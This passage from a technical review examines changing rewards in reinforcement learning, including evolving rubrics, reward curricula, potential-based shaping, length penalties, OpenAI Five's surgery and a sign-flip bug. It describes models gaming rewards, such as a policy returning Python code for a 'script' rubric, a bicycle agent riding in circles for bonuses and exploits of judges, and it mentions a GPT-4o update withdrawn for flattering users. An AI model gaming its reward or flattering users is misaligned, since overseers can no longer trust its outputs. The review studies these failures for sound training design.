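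Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, leave the reward fixed and update the advice that the policy receives. In their system, ECHO, the policy attempts a task and receives a score s_o from the environment. A second model writes eight separate diagnoses of the attempt, and the policy tries again with each one. They call the second model a critic, but it writes feedback and does not predict returns. If a new attempt scores s_r, its diagnosis earns

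$$\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}$$

The feedback model receives a reward of 0.29 for raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for raising one from 0.10 to 0.15. This encourages it to look for small flaws in attempts that are already good.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, freezing the feedback model lowered results on all four tasks:

| Task | GRPO without feedback | ECHO, frozen feedback model | ECHO |
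|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld, simulated experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch, question answering | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On ALFWorld and SciWorld, feedback from a frozen model led to worse results than no feedback. Li and colleagues attribute this to staleness, since the policy's typical mistakes change as it improves. The WebShop results are consistent with this explanation, as the frozen version started well and fell behind later. But the frozen model also never learned the task, so the ablation can't separate the effect of outdated feedback from the effect of an untrained feedback model. A fairer test would train the feedback model for half the run and then freeze it.

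ECHO avoids most of the problems of a changing reward because the environment's score never changes. However, it inherits any fault in that score, so if the score is biased, the feedback model learns to exploit the bias too.

### Rubrics that change during training

Rubrics are text, so a system can change the reward without training a reward model. DR Tulu, the research agent with evolving rubrics, finds new criteria by comparing all the rollouts for a prompt with one another. Online Rubrics, an earlier method, finds them by comparing responses from the current policy with those from a reference policy.

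Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that such comparisons often pick up incidental differences, and that these methods add rubrics but never rewrite them. Flawed criteria stay in use as new ones are added, and some criteria contradict each other. The verifier also becomes less accurate as the list grows.

In CARE's basic setup, the reward is the share of rubrics that a response satisfies, so adding rubrics also reduces the weight of the existing ones. Suppose a response meets four of five rubrics and scores 0.8. If the system adds five more that the response fails, its score drops to 0.4, and each original rubric counts half as much. Rubrics can also conflict. If one requires two named studies and another requires a single sentence without references, no response can earn full marks, and the policy may learn to satisfy whichever is easier.

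CARE uses an anchor to decide what to change. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes one answer for each prompt with the rubrics in view, and two other frontier models check it. During training, CARE takes these steps for each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the verifier scores them with the current rubrics.
2. A judge compares the highest-scoring response with the anchor.
3. If the response has exploited a rubric, the judge rewrites that rubric or adds a ban on the exploit. Breaking a ban reduces the whole reward to zero.
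4. If there is no exploit, the judge finds the most important difference in quality and turns it into a new or sharper rubric.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, which met the rubric's requirement for "a script". CARE then changed the rubric to prohibit programming scripts. In the rubric for a question about music and plant growth, CARE replaced a requirement for specific studies with one for at least two named studies.

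CARE revises rubrics at every step, but a revision takes effect only when its prompt comes up again. One pass through the data takes about 94 steps, so in a 300-step run most prompts use a revised rubric only twice. The training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, when the stricter versions first took effect.

The ablations started from a 7-billion-parameter base model. The last column gives the share of instructions for which the model met every constraint:

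| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the anchors | 1.3 | 82.2 | 61.7% |
| Static rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8% |
| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1% |
| Repairing exploits, without anchors | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3% |
| Repairing exploits, with anchors | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4% |
| Sharpening rubrics only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2% |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5% |

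Changing the rubrics without an anchor gave worse results than keeping them static on two of the three benchmarks, probably because the judge made poor repairs. Other frontier models agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions when it had the anchor, but only 65% when it did not.

CARE's gain depends on extra information from a stronger model as well as on updating. Imitating the same anchors helped much less, so their text alone does not explain the result. The experiments lack a run that uses the anchors to improve the rubrics before training and then keeps the rubrics fixed. Some evidence suggests that timing matters. Under static rubrics, the policy's win rate against the anchors peaked near step 100 and then fell, while under CARE it kept rising, to 47%.

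*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the rubrics. This rubric generator and the policy share one base model, with a small set of extra weights for each role. At every step the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubric sets, and a fixed judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer with each set. An answer's reward is its average score across the sets.

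The generator's rubrics should separate the answers, cover different aspects of quality, resemble a reference rubric, and help the policy revise its answers. Separation alone would be a poor guide because a criterion such as "uses more than 200 words" separates a group perfectly if half the answers are long. A criterion about accuracy also stops separating answers once they are all accurate. Favouring rubrics that resemble the reference discourages the generator from drifting towards irrelevant criteria such as length.

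On difficult HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6% of the available points when trained with EvoRubrics and 27.8% when trained with the benchmark's own static rubrics. With a frozen rubric generator, the score fell between the two, so part of the gain came from using generated rubrics and part from training the generator. The size of each part is uncertain because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used the same judge for training and evaluation, so any exploit of that judge would raise the evaluation score too.

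### Rewards from the policy's own confidence or votes

Some methods need no outside judge, because they reward the policy for being confident or for agreeing with itself. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that the policy gives its own response. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-H(\pi_\theta)$$

where H is the policy's entropy. The drift term is zero here, as it was for the KL penalty, so ordinary training follows the exact gradient and steadily lowers the entropy. The maximum is a policy that always writes the same response, whether or not it is right. The process also speeds itself up. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the more common of two answers earns 0.41 more than the other. At 0.9 and 0.1, it earns 2.20 more.

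With a majority vote, the policy answers each question many times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. If the policy is right 60% of the time on 70 two-answer questions and 40% of the time on another 30, its overall accuracy is 54%. With enough votes per question, training pushes the policy towards its more common answer on every question. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the policy becomes wrong every time on the other 30 questions.

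That improvement is real, but the policy only learns to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would already have produced. Once all the answers to a question agree, every reward is 1 and every group advantage is zero. The policy then cannot recover a right answer it has stopped giving, unless something learned from other questions carries over. An occasional check against known answers would reveal the problem even though the reward is at its maximum.

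A model that grades its own answers can use more information than a vote does, but it still needs outside evidence to judge well. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-rewarding training plateaued because the model's judgment improved more slowly than its writing. They also trained URPO without preference data, using only checkable problems and self-scored instructions. The resulting judge scored 62.4 on RewardBench. The base model scored 57.2 before this training, and every model trained on a mixture that included preference data scored above 84.

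Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics without reference rubrics. The generator earned rewards for separating answers, covering different aspects and raising the policy's score under its own rubric:

| Qwen3, 4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 6.8 | 47.8% |
| After supervised warm-up | 23.8% | 45.7% | 6.4 | 38.8% |
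| EvoRubrics without references | 34.0% | 41.7% | 4.8 | 34.5% |
| EvoRubrics with references | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.1 | 53.9% |

Without references, the policy improved on the benchmark it trained for but fell below the original model on the other three. Much of the loss on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench happened during the supervised warm-up, before any rubric changed. On MT-Bench, most of the loss came after the warm-up. The version with references started from the same warm-up and recovered on all three, so the broader improvement came from the references.

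## Planned changes to reward terms and weights

A reward curriculum usually phases in a penalty, such as one for energy use, or phases out a guiding bonus, such as one for moving towards the goal. Engineers plan these changes in advance, but a badly designed stage can still make the agent lose a skill or learn the wrong one.

### Why penalties come later

A reward with two parts can be written as

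$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

Here r_base rewards the task, r_aux contains the penalties, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In this invented example, a robot arm must move an object without large or jerky movements:

| Behaviour | r_base | r_aux | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy attempts | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
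| Skilled movement | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Skilled movement gets the highest reward at both w = 0 and w = 0.5, but an untrained robot can manage only clumsy attempts. At w = 0.5 these score worse than standing still, so the robot may stop moving before it has learned the task. At w = 0 they score better than standing still, which gives the robot an incentive to keep practising.

### A two-stage curriculum for robots

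*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) tested this idea in simulation with SAC and TD3, another off-policy algorithm. Training starts with w = 0. Once the task reward levels off, w rises linearly to its target over 200,000 steps and then stays there.

The system detects the plateau by fitting a line to recent task rewards, using a method that limits the influence of outliers. It switches when the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten consecutive measurements. The task reward must also be at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned, because the reward curve is also flat before a policy starts to learn.

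The replay buffer stores the reward terms r_base and r_aux separately. The algorithm combines them using the current weight w each time it draws a batch, so experience from the first stage never has an outdated reward.

The comparison runs trained on the full reward from the start. The figures average the last 50,000 steps over three seeds:

| Benchmark | Target w | Measure | Full reward throughout | Curriculum |
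|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, four robot-arm tasks | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot avoiding obstacles | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 12 tasks | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The gains are large, but they come from only three seeds and depend on the target weight. On ManiSkill3 at a target of 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. The reason may be the same as in the invented example, where skilled movement at w = 0.75 earns 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0, no more than standing still, and at any higher weight standing still is the best policy. Because a curriculum leaves the final reward unchanged, it can help a policy find the best behaviour under that reward but can't change which behaviour is best.

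The factor (1 − w) can cause the same problem by shrinking the task reward. The mobile robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal, and Freitag and colleagues kept this bonus outside the weighted sum. When they put it inside, a target weight of 0.5 halved it in the second stage. The SAC version then learned the task less well, and a policy that only satisfied the auxiliary terms scored better.

On the mobile robot, ordinary TD3 earned a slightly higher average reward than the curriculum version but reached the goal no more often. It took smaller actions and tended to run slightly longer episodes, and the auxiliary terms rewarded both.

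### When and how fast to switch

Freitag and colleagues also compared switching rules on five tasks. Fixed switches after 500,000 or 1 million steps worked about as well as the automatic ones. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse, though still clearly better than using the full reward from the start. The first stage therefore has to be long enough for the agent to learn the task, but beyond that its exact length matters little.

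Two other automatic rules added penalties only after either the task reward or the policy's loss reached a fixed threshold. On a swimming task, the runs never reached these thresholds, so the rules never added the penalties. Those runs had the highest task rewards in the comparison, which could have made the rules look better than they were.

Instant and gradual switches performed similarly, though longer transitions did slightly better. Freitag and colleagues had expected this because the first reward is part of the second, so both push the policy in partly the same direction. Replacing a reward model is a harder case because the new model may reverse the old one's rankings, so this result is weak evidence that a sudden replacement is safe.

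In a further test on two tasks with two seeds, the researchers reset the networks at the switch. Training became unstable but soon recovered, and final performance was similar. When they emptied the buffer instead, rewards varied more, but final performance was again similar. Because w rose slowly, the emptied buffer refilled with experience from a policy that was still training mainly on the task.

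Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) got a different result with an earlier version of the method, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. They switched instantly to the reward r_b + w_c r_c, which adds penalties without reducing the task reward. With four seeds on three tasks, resetting the networks substantially lowered performance, while emptying the buffer made little difference. The results may differ because the reset networks in 2024 had to learn the task under the full penalty, whereas those in 2026 had another period with a small w. The two tests also used different algorithms, TD3 in 2024 and SAC in 2026, so the cause is uncertain.

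In the 2024 experiments, the curriculum helped most on tasks that the policy could learn without the penalties but not with them. It made little difference when the task required small actions, as in balancing a pole on a cart, or when the policy could not learn the task even without penalties. However, Freitag and colleagues report that a policy that succeeded in the first stage sometimes got worse in the second.

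### A stacking robot that lost its first skill

Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to stack three cubes. The first stage rewarded placing one cube, and each later stage added another. Training moved to the next stage when the success rate passed 90%.

In their first attempt, the cubes always came in the same order, and the policy received zeros in place of the positions of cubes not yet in use. It learned to place the first cube but lost that ability when the second stage began. The final success rate was 0% after 30 billion steps. Here too the reward for the second stage included the reward for the first, so keeping the earlier reward does not guarantee that the policy will keep the skill.

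Anca and colleagues blame the inputs rather than the reward. When the second cube's position replaced the zeros, the policy and critic received inputs unlike any they had trained on. But showing all the positions from the start did not help, as the variants show:

| Variant | Cube positions | Episode ends when | Order of cubes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Current cubes only | Current cubes are in place | Fixed | 0% |
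| All positions visible | All | Current cubes are in place | Fixed | 0% |
| Baseline | All | All three are in place | Fixed | 81% |
| Random order | All | Current cubes are in place | New each episode | 90% |

The solution was to choose a new order in every episode, which trained the network to use every cube's position from the beginning. This also reduced training from 30 billion steps to 21.5 billion.

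The baseline result suggests another cause. The baseline used a fixed order and staged rewards, but it let the episode continue until all three cubes were in place, and it reached 81%. In the failed runs, first-stage episodes ended as soon as the first cube was in place, so the policy had no practice at continuing from there. A curriculum that changes the reward often also changes the inputs or when episodes end, and engineers should test these changes separately before attributing a failure to the reward.

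### A truck that learned to slow down

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found almost no benefit from a reward curriculum. They trained a simulated truck to drive 2.2 kilometres on a motorway, using costs in euros as its reward. The first stage penalised collisions and charged for the driver's time. The second added the cost of energy, and the third added revenue for reaching the destination. They compared this with training on the complete reward for the same total number of steps. The table gives the share of trips completed, averaged over five trained models:

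| Reward | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | No curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs | 44.80% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.50% |
| Costs divided by distance travelled | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.50% | 73.25% |

With actual costs, the truck's average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second when the energy cost was added to the reward. Pathare and colleagues explain that the driver's wages favour fast driving and the energy cost favours slow driving.

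The paper's figures also imply that the best policy in the second stage was not to drive at all. At 22 metres per second, the trip takes 100 seconds and costs about 2.3 cents per second in wages and energy, or €1.47 in total after applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Standing still until the time limit costs only wages, which come to €1.38 after discounting. The revenue in the third stage made driving worthwhile again, but by then the policy had learned to creep along, and it did not recover.

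Dividing the costs by distance removed most of this conflict, raising the completion rate without a curriculum from 2.50% to 73.25%. The curriculum added only another 0.25 percentage points, so balancing the reward mattered far more than staging it. In a separate experiment with a slightly different reward and no curriculum, multiplying the revenue by 36 produced a completion rate of 98.8%.

The order of the stages may explain part of the contrast between the truck and the robots. Freitag and colleagues taught the robots the task first and added the penalties later, while in the truck's training most of the penalties came first and the reward for arriving came last. Engineers can check each stage before training by calculating how much reward obvious shortcuts, such as standing still, would earn in it.

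### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Penalties are supposed to change the best policy. Hints should only help the agent find it sooner, but a badly designed hint can change it too. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles instead, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

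Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. Engineers give each state s a potential Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is, and the agent earns an extra reward of

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. Leaving aside the discount, moving to a better state pays exactly as much as moving back costs, so riding in a circle earns nothing overall.

Early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training:

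$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

Here t is the time at which the agent was in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. To see why this works, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1},k+1)-\Phi(s_k,k)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)$$

The discounted sum of shaping rewards adds each intermediate state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Both terms have the same time and power of γ, so they cancel. If the final state's potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀,0) remains. That term depends on the starting state, not the agent's actions, so it shifts every policy's return equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

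A network that learns the potential won't necessarily output zero for the final state. A positive value would reward the agent for ending the episode in that state, so engineers have to set it to zero themselves.

The formula also shows how to fade out a hint safely. If the hint's weight w_t falls at every step, the potential should be w_tΦ(s), which gives a shaping reward of γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s). Multiplying the original F by w_t would instead leave a small uncancelled bonus for visiting states with high potential. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this, because the potential then stays fixed within each episode.

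The guarantee does not cover penalties for energy or jerky movement, since these are meant to change which policy is best. It also covers only which policy is best, not whether learning is faster or more stable.

### Recomputing only half of a shaping reward

An off-policy system that relabels its buffer must recompute both potentials in each shaping reward. Suppose that γ = 1 and an agent passes through a waypoint on its way to the goal. The start and goal have a potential of 0, and the waypoint has a potential of 2. A later update raises the waypoint's potential to 5:

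| Potentials in the stored rewards | Entering the waypoint | Leaving it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| New on both | +5 | −5 | 0 |

If the system updates only the arrival potentials, every visit to the waypoint earns 3 points. The agent can collect them repeatedly by leaving and coming back, as the bicycle rider did.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that updating both potentials in every buffer entry preserves the best policy because the buffer then contains ordinary fixed-potential shaping. This is a different reason from the one Devlin and Kudenko proved. However, each further update changes the critic's targets. Storing the original potentials with each entry does not solve this either, because a batch then mixes rewards computed with many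 versions of the potentials. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the Devlin and Kudenko result to improve a learned potential throughout training. The method recomputes the stored rewards after each update, but Bahrpeyma finds it unclear from the published description whether it refreshes both potentials or only one, and therefore treats the claimed guarantee as unverified.

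Refreshing both potentials would also make the critic easier to correct than it is after most reward changes. With a fixed potential, the correct shaped value is Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so updating the potential changes that value by Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s). Engineers know both potentials, so in principle they could add this difference to the critic's predictions instead of waiting for the critic to relearn them.

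### A published guarantee that failed

People often find it easier to reward good actions than to write a potential function. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such reward, which they called advice, into a changing potential. Their method trains a second value function, Φ(s,a), on the negative of the advice. Once Φ has converged, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the advice on average. They claimed that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero.

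Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the proof. For an action taken at time t, the later shaping rewards sum to −Φ_t(s,a), not −Φ₀(s,a). By then Φ is no longer zero and differs between actions, so this term can change which action looks best.

They confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the potential Φ_t back when choosing actions fixed the problem, but good advice then slowed learning. The potential had kept changing since the agent earned its earlier shaping rewards, so the correction no longer matched them.

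In their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns Q from the original reward and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a), where ξ falls from 1 to 0. The advice therefore guides early exploration and then disappears. With good advice, the method sped up learning on a larger grid and on pole balancing. With bad advice, the agent still found the best route on the small grid. However, the researchers tuned how fast ξ fell, and on the small grid bad advice needed a much faster decay than good advice, so a team that doesn't know how good its advice is would have to guess the rate.

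### Length, format and token limits in language models

Language model teams use staged rewards mainly to control how long a model reasons. A token limit can act as part of the reward. If answers cut off at the limit count as wrong, a correct 10,000-token solution receives no reward under an 8,000-token limit but full reward under a 16,000-token limit.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way. Under a limit of about 8,000 tokens, its problem-solving ability fell as it learned to shorten its reasoning, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the limit rose to about 16,000, the average response grew from 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 55% to 62%, and then both levelled off. Raising the limit to 24,000 and 32,000 tokens had a similar effect. These figures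 show that the model used the extra tokens, but they don't show that starting with a short limit was better than starting with a long one, because they compare successive stages of a single run.

Other schedules become stricter over time. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that gradually tightens the length limit and keeps the most concise model that still performs acceptably. The performance check is important because accuracy can collapse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that this happens once answers are shorter than a model needs, although its experiments used a fixed penalty. Small models may reach that point sooner, since the penalty shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers much less than a 7-billion-parameter model's.

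*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) makes a theoretical case for delaying the length penalty. If accuracy depends on length L and the penalty is λL, the best length satisfies

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(L)}{dL}=\lambda$$

Training therefore stops lengthening answers while extra tokens would still improve accuracy. The proposed schedule rewards length at first and penalises it only after validation accuracy has levelled off. But the same equation holds once the penalty applies. If another 1,000 tokens would add one percentage point of accuracy and incur a penalty equivalent to two points, the shorter answer receives a higher reward, regardless of when the penalty began. Delaying the penalty can help only if the model learns something in the first stage that it keeps when its answers become shorter.

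*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) first trains with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, then adds a length penalty. The final models gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. However, reinforcement learning with a 4,096-token limit and no length penalty also shortened the answers, so the penalty accounts for only part of the reduction.

A format reward often stops affecting training even when no one has scheduled its reduction. In GRPO, once every response in a group has the right format, all of them earn the same format reward, such as 0.1, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. Removing the term at that point has no effect on those groups, but the policy then gets no reward for returning to the format if it later drifts from it.

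Standard GRPO can also defeat a gradual length penalty. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct, two of them with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. Every answer earns 1 before the penalty:

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Scores | Advantages after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999, 0.999, 0.997, 0.997 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

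When rewards are divided by the standard deviation of their group, and a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the smallest penalty has the same effect as one 100 times larger. A schedule that raises the penalty slowly from zero therefore still produces a sudden change in these groups. The penalty phases in gradually only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead keeps a small penalty small, provided the batch contains both right and wrong answers.

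*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, questions whether complicated length penalties are needed. It uses the simplest one, cutting off answers at a limit, and attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation. Its method normalises rewards over the batch, clips policy updates more loosely and samples prompts dynamically. It shortened answers by more than 70% and was more accurate than all previous baselines. As in the truck example, a team whose model loses accuracy under a length penalty should check how training scales the reward before adding more stages.

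## Editing the reward in a long run and detecting mistakes

Engineers often make unplanned changes to a reward. Weeks into a run, they may find a bug, want to discourage a bad behavior or have a new signal to add. They must then continue from the current policy, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose to continue a single run through repeated changes when it trained OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2. The run, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and produced a policy that beat the world champions. About every two weeks, the team changed the network, its inputs, the available actions or the game itself. The team had to make some of these changes because Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions.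 It moved to one of those versions only eight days before the match against the champions.

Training from scratch after each change would have cost too much, so the team used what they called surgery. They converted the old network into one that fitted the new set-up and played equally well. If the inputs, actions and game stayed the same, the new policy had to give every action the same probability as the old one:

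$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{for every observation } o$$

To add an input, for example, they set all the weights leading from it to zero, so it had no effect at first. Training could then change those weights if the input proved useful.

After each surgery, the team kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the optimiser's running averages could adjust and the supply of new games could settle. The critic's weights stayed fixed along with the policy's, so this period did not warm up the critic.

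The team introduced new actions and rules gradually where they could, raising the share of games that included them from 0% to 100%. When they instead switched control of buyback, which brings a dead hero back into play, from a script to the policy all at once, the policy used it badly and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. If skill fell during a gradual introduction, the team reverted the change and tried again more slowly.

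A team could introduce a new reward version the same way, on a growing share of prompts, as long as it scores all responses to a given prompt with the same version.

### Which changes touched the reward

The published log lists surgeries on 15 dates and no changes to the reward, but Berner and colleagues left out minor changes, including adjustments to reward weights. They wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, and made small adjustments to it when the game's version changed.

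The largest documented change was to a setting called team spirit, τ, which controls how far the five heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The team raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the run. They usually spread such changes over one to three days, which also gave the critic time to adjust.

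They added another term because the heroes had begun to move around as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The team assigned each hero to certain lanes (the main paths between the bases) and subtracted 0.15 points for every second the hero spent outside them. A later small-scale test found little benefit from this penalty.

The team also lengthened the time horizon for future rewards from 60 seconds to 840. This changed the returns that the critic had to predict, even though the individual rewards stayed the same. With a constant reward at every step, the return would become 14 times as large.

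OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that a policy can survive frequent changes to its game and network. It is much weaker evidence about sudden changes to the reward, because its documented reward changes were few and mostly small or gradual.

### What Rerun showed

To check whether surgery had been worthwhile, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game with the final network design. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by the championship match. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training.

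Continuing had therefore left OpenAI Five weaker than an agent trained from scratch. But Rerun depended on what the team had learned over ten months about what to build. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining for two months after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months, though in that case they would probably have made fewer changes. Their experience suggests using surgery while the design is still changing and considering a restart once it has settled.

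The comparison cannot show which changes were harmful, since Rerun avoided all of them at once. One incident suggests that the order of changes matters. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five learned to play with it without trouble, but in Rerun both reward and skill fell as the agents began to use it. When the team banned the item, skill rose again.

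Berner and colleagues suspect the reward setting was responsible. OpenAI Five trained with the item only after team spirit had reached 1, whereas Rerun trained with it from the start, when team spirit was 0.3. An item that passes between players may make individual rewards too variable for the critic to predict. They did not test this explanation.

### Resets and a new penalty in a language model run

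Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe similar interventions at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO in eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Most decisions responded to what they saw in the previous run:

| Run | Reason for the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Started with mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles |
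| 2 | Validation scores fell | Reset the reference policy and optimiser |
| 3 | Wider range of tasks | Added instruction-following tasks |
| 4 and 5 | Answers repeated themselves and failed to end | Added a penalty for answers that did not end properly |
| 6 and 7 | Improvement levelled off | Doubled the responses per prompt to 32, with two more resets |
| 8 | Longer answers | Doubled the token limit to about 16,000 and returned to 16 responses |

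Only the penalty in run 4 changed the score of answers the model was already writing. It shortened responses modestly, but the paper includes no comparison run without the penalty.

In a reset, the team replaced the KL penalty's reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. They had noticed that the penalty could dominate training as the policy moved away from its original reference. When they extended run 1 without a reset, its score on programming contest problems fell sharply, while training after the reset continued to improve. Because the reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, this single comparison does not show which change mattered.

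Resetting the reference policy can also preserve an exploit, just as continuing from the previous round's policy can preserve an old reward model's errors. Suppose the current policy writes an exploit 98% of the time, the original reference wrote it 50% of the time, and a patch makes the exploit score 0.2 less than a normal answer. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes the exploit 12% of the time under the original reference, but 87% if engineers first reset the reference to the current policy. The effect would be negligible at Liu and colleagues' β of 0.0001, but a team with a stronger KL penalty should choose a reference from before the exploit appeared.

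### A bug that flipped two signs

Ziegler and colleagues made an accidental edit while training a language model to continue stories cheerfully. During a rewrite of the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, because it also turns the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too. They do not print the faulty code, but their description fits a penalty whose sign flipped twice and so ended up correct (r is the reward model's score and ρ is the original language model):

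| What training maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ), as intended | Fluent and cheerful |
| −r + β log(π/ρ), with the whole reward reversed | Incoherent |
| −r − β log(π/ρ), with the penalty reversed twice | Fluent and as bad as possible |

In the last row, the best policy is proportional to ρ exp(−r/β). At β = 1, a continuation that scores 3 points below average becomes about 20 times as likely relative to an average one. The correct code would have given the same boost to a continuation 3 points above average.

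The labellers' instructions determined what "as bad as possible" meant. Labellers were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even when it was happy in tone. The reward model had learned to give such text very low scores, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the story's opening.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training finished. They suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets workers stop the production line when they see a fault. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have halted the run.

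A stop cord works only while people are looking at the policy's current outputs. If a frozen reward model or an automated judge does all the scoring, people might not look at them for days. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes conditions, fixed in advance, that automatically stop a run if the policy's entropy collapses, responses more than double in length, or a reward term reaches its maximum early. These might have missed the sign bug, because the text was fluent and the continuations had a fixed length of 24 tokens. Running a few good and bad examples through the complete reward code after the rewrite would have exposed the bug before training began.

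### Signals added between releases

The reward change in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, was made between releases rather than during a run. OpenAI trains each update with a new round of post-training, in which engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. One of the adjustments in this update was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

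Relabelling old rewards or warming up the critic would not have solved this problem, because a policy trained on the new mixture from the start would have had the same incentive to flatter.

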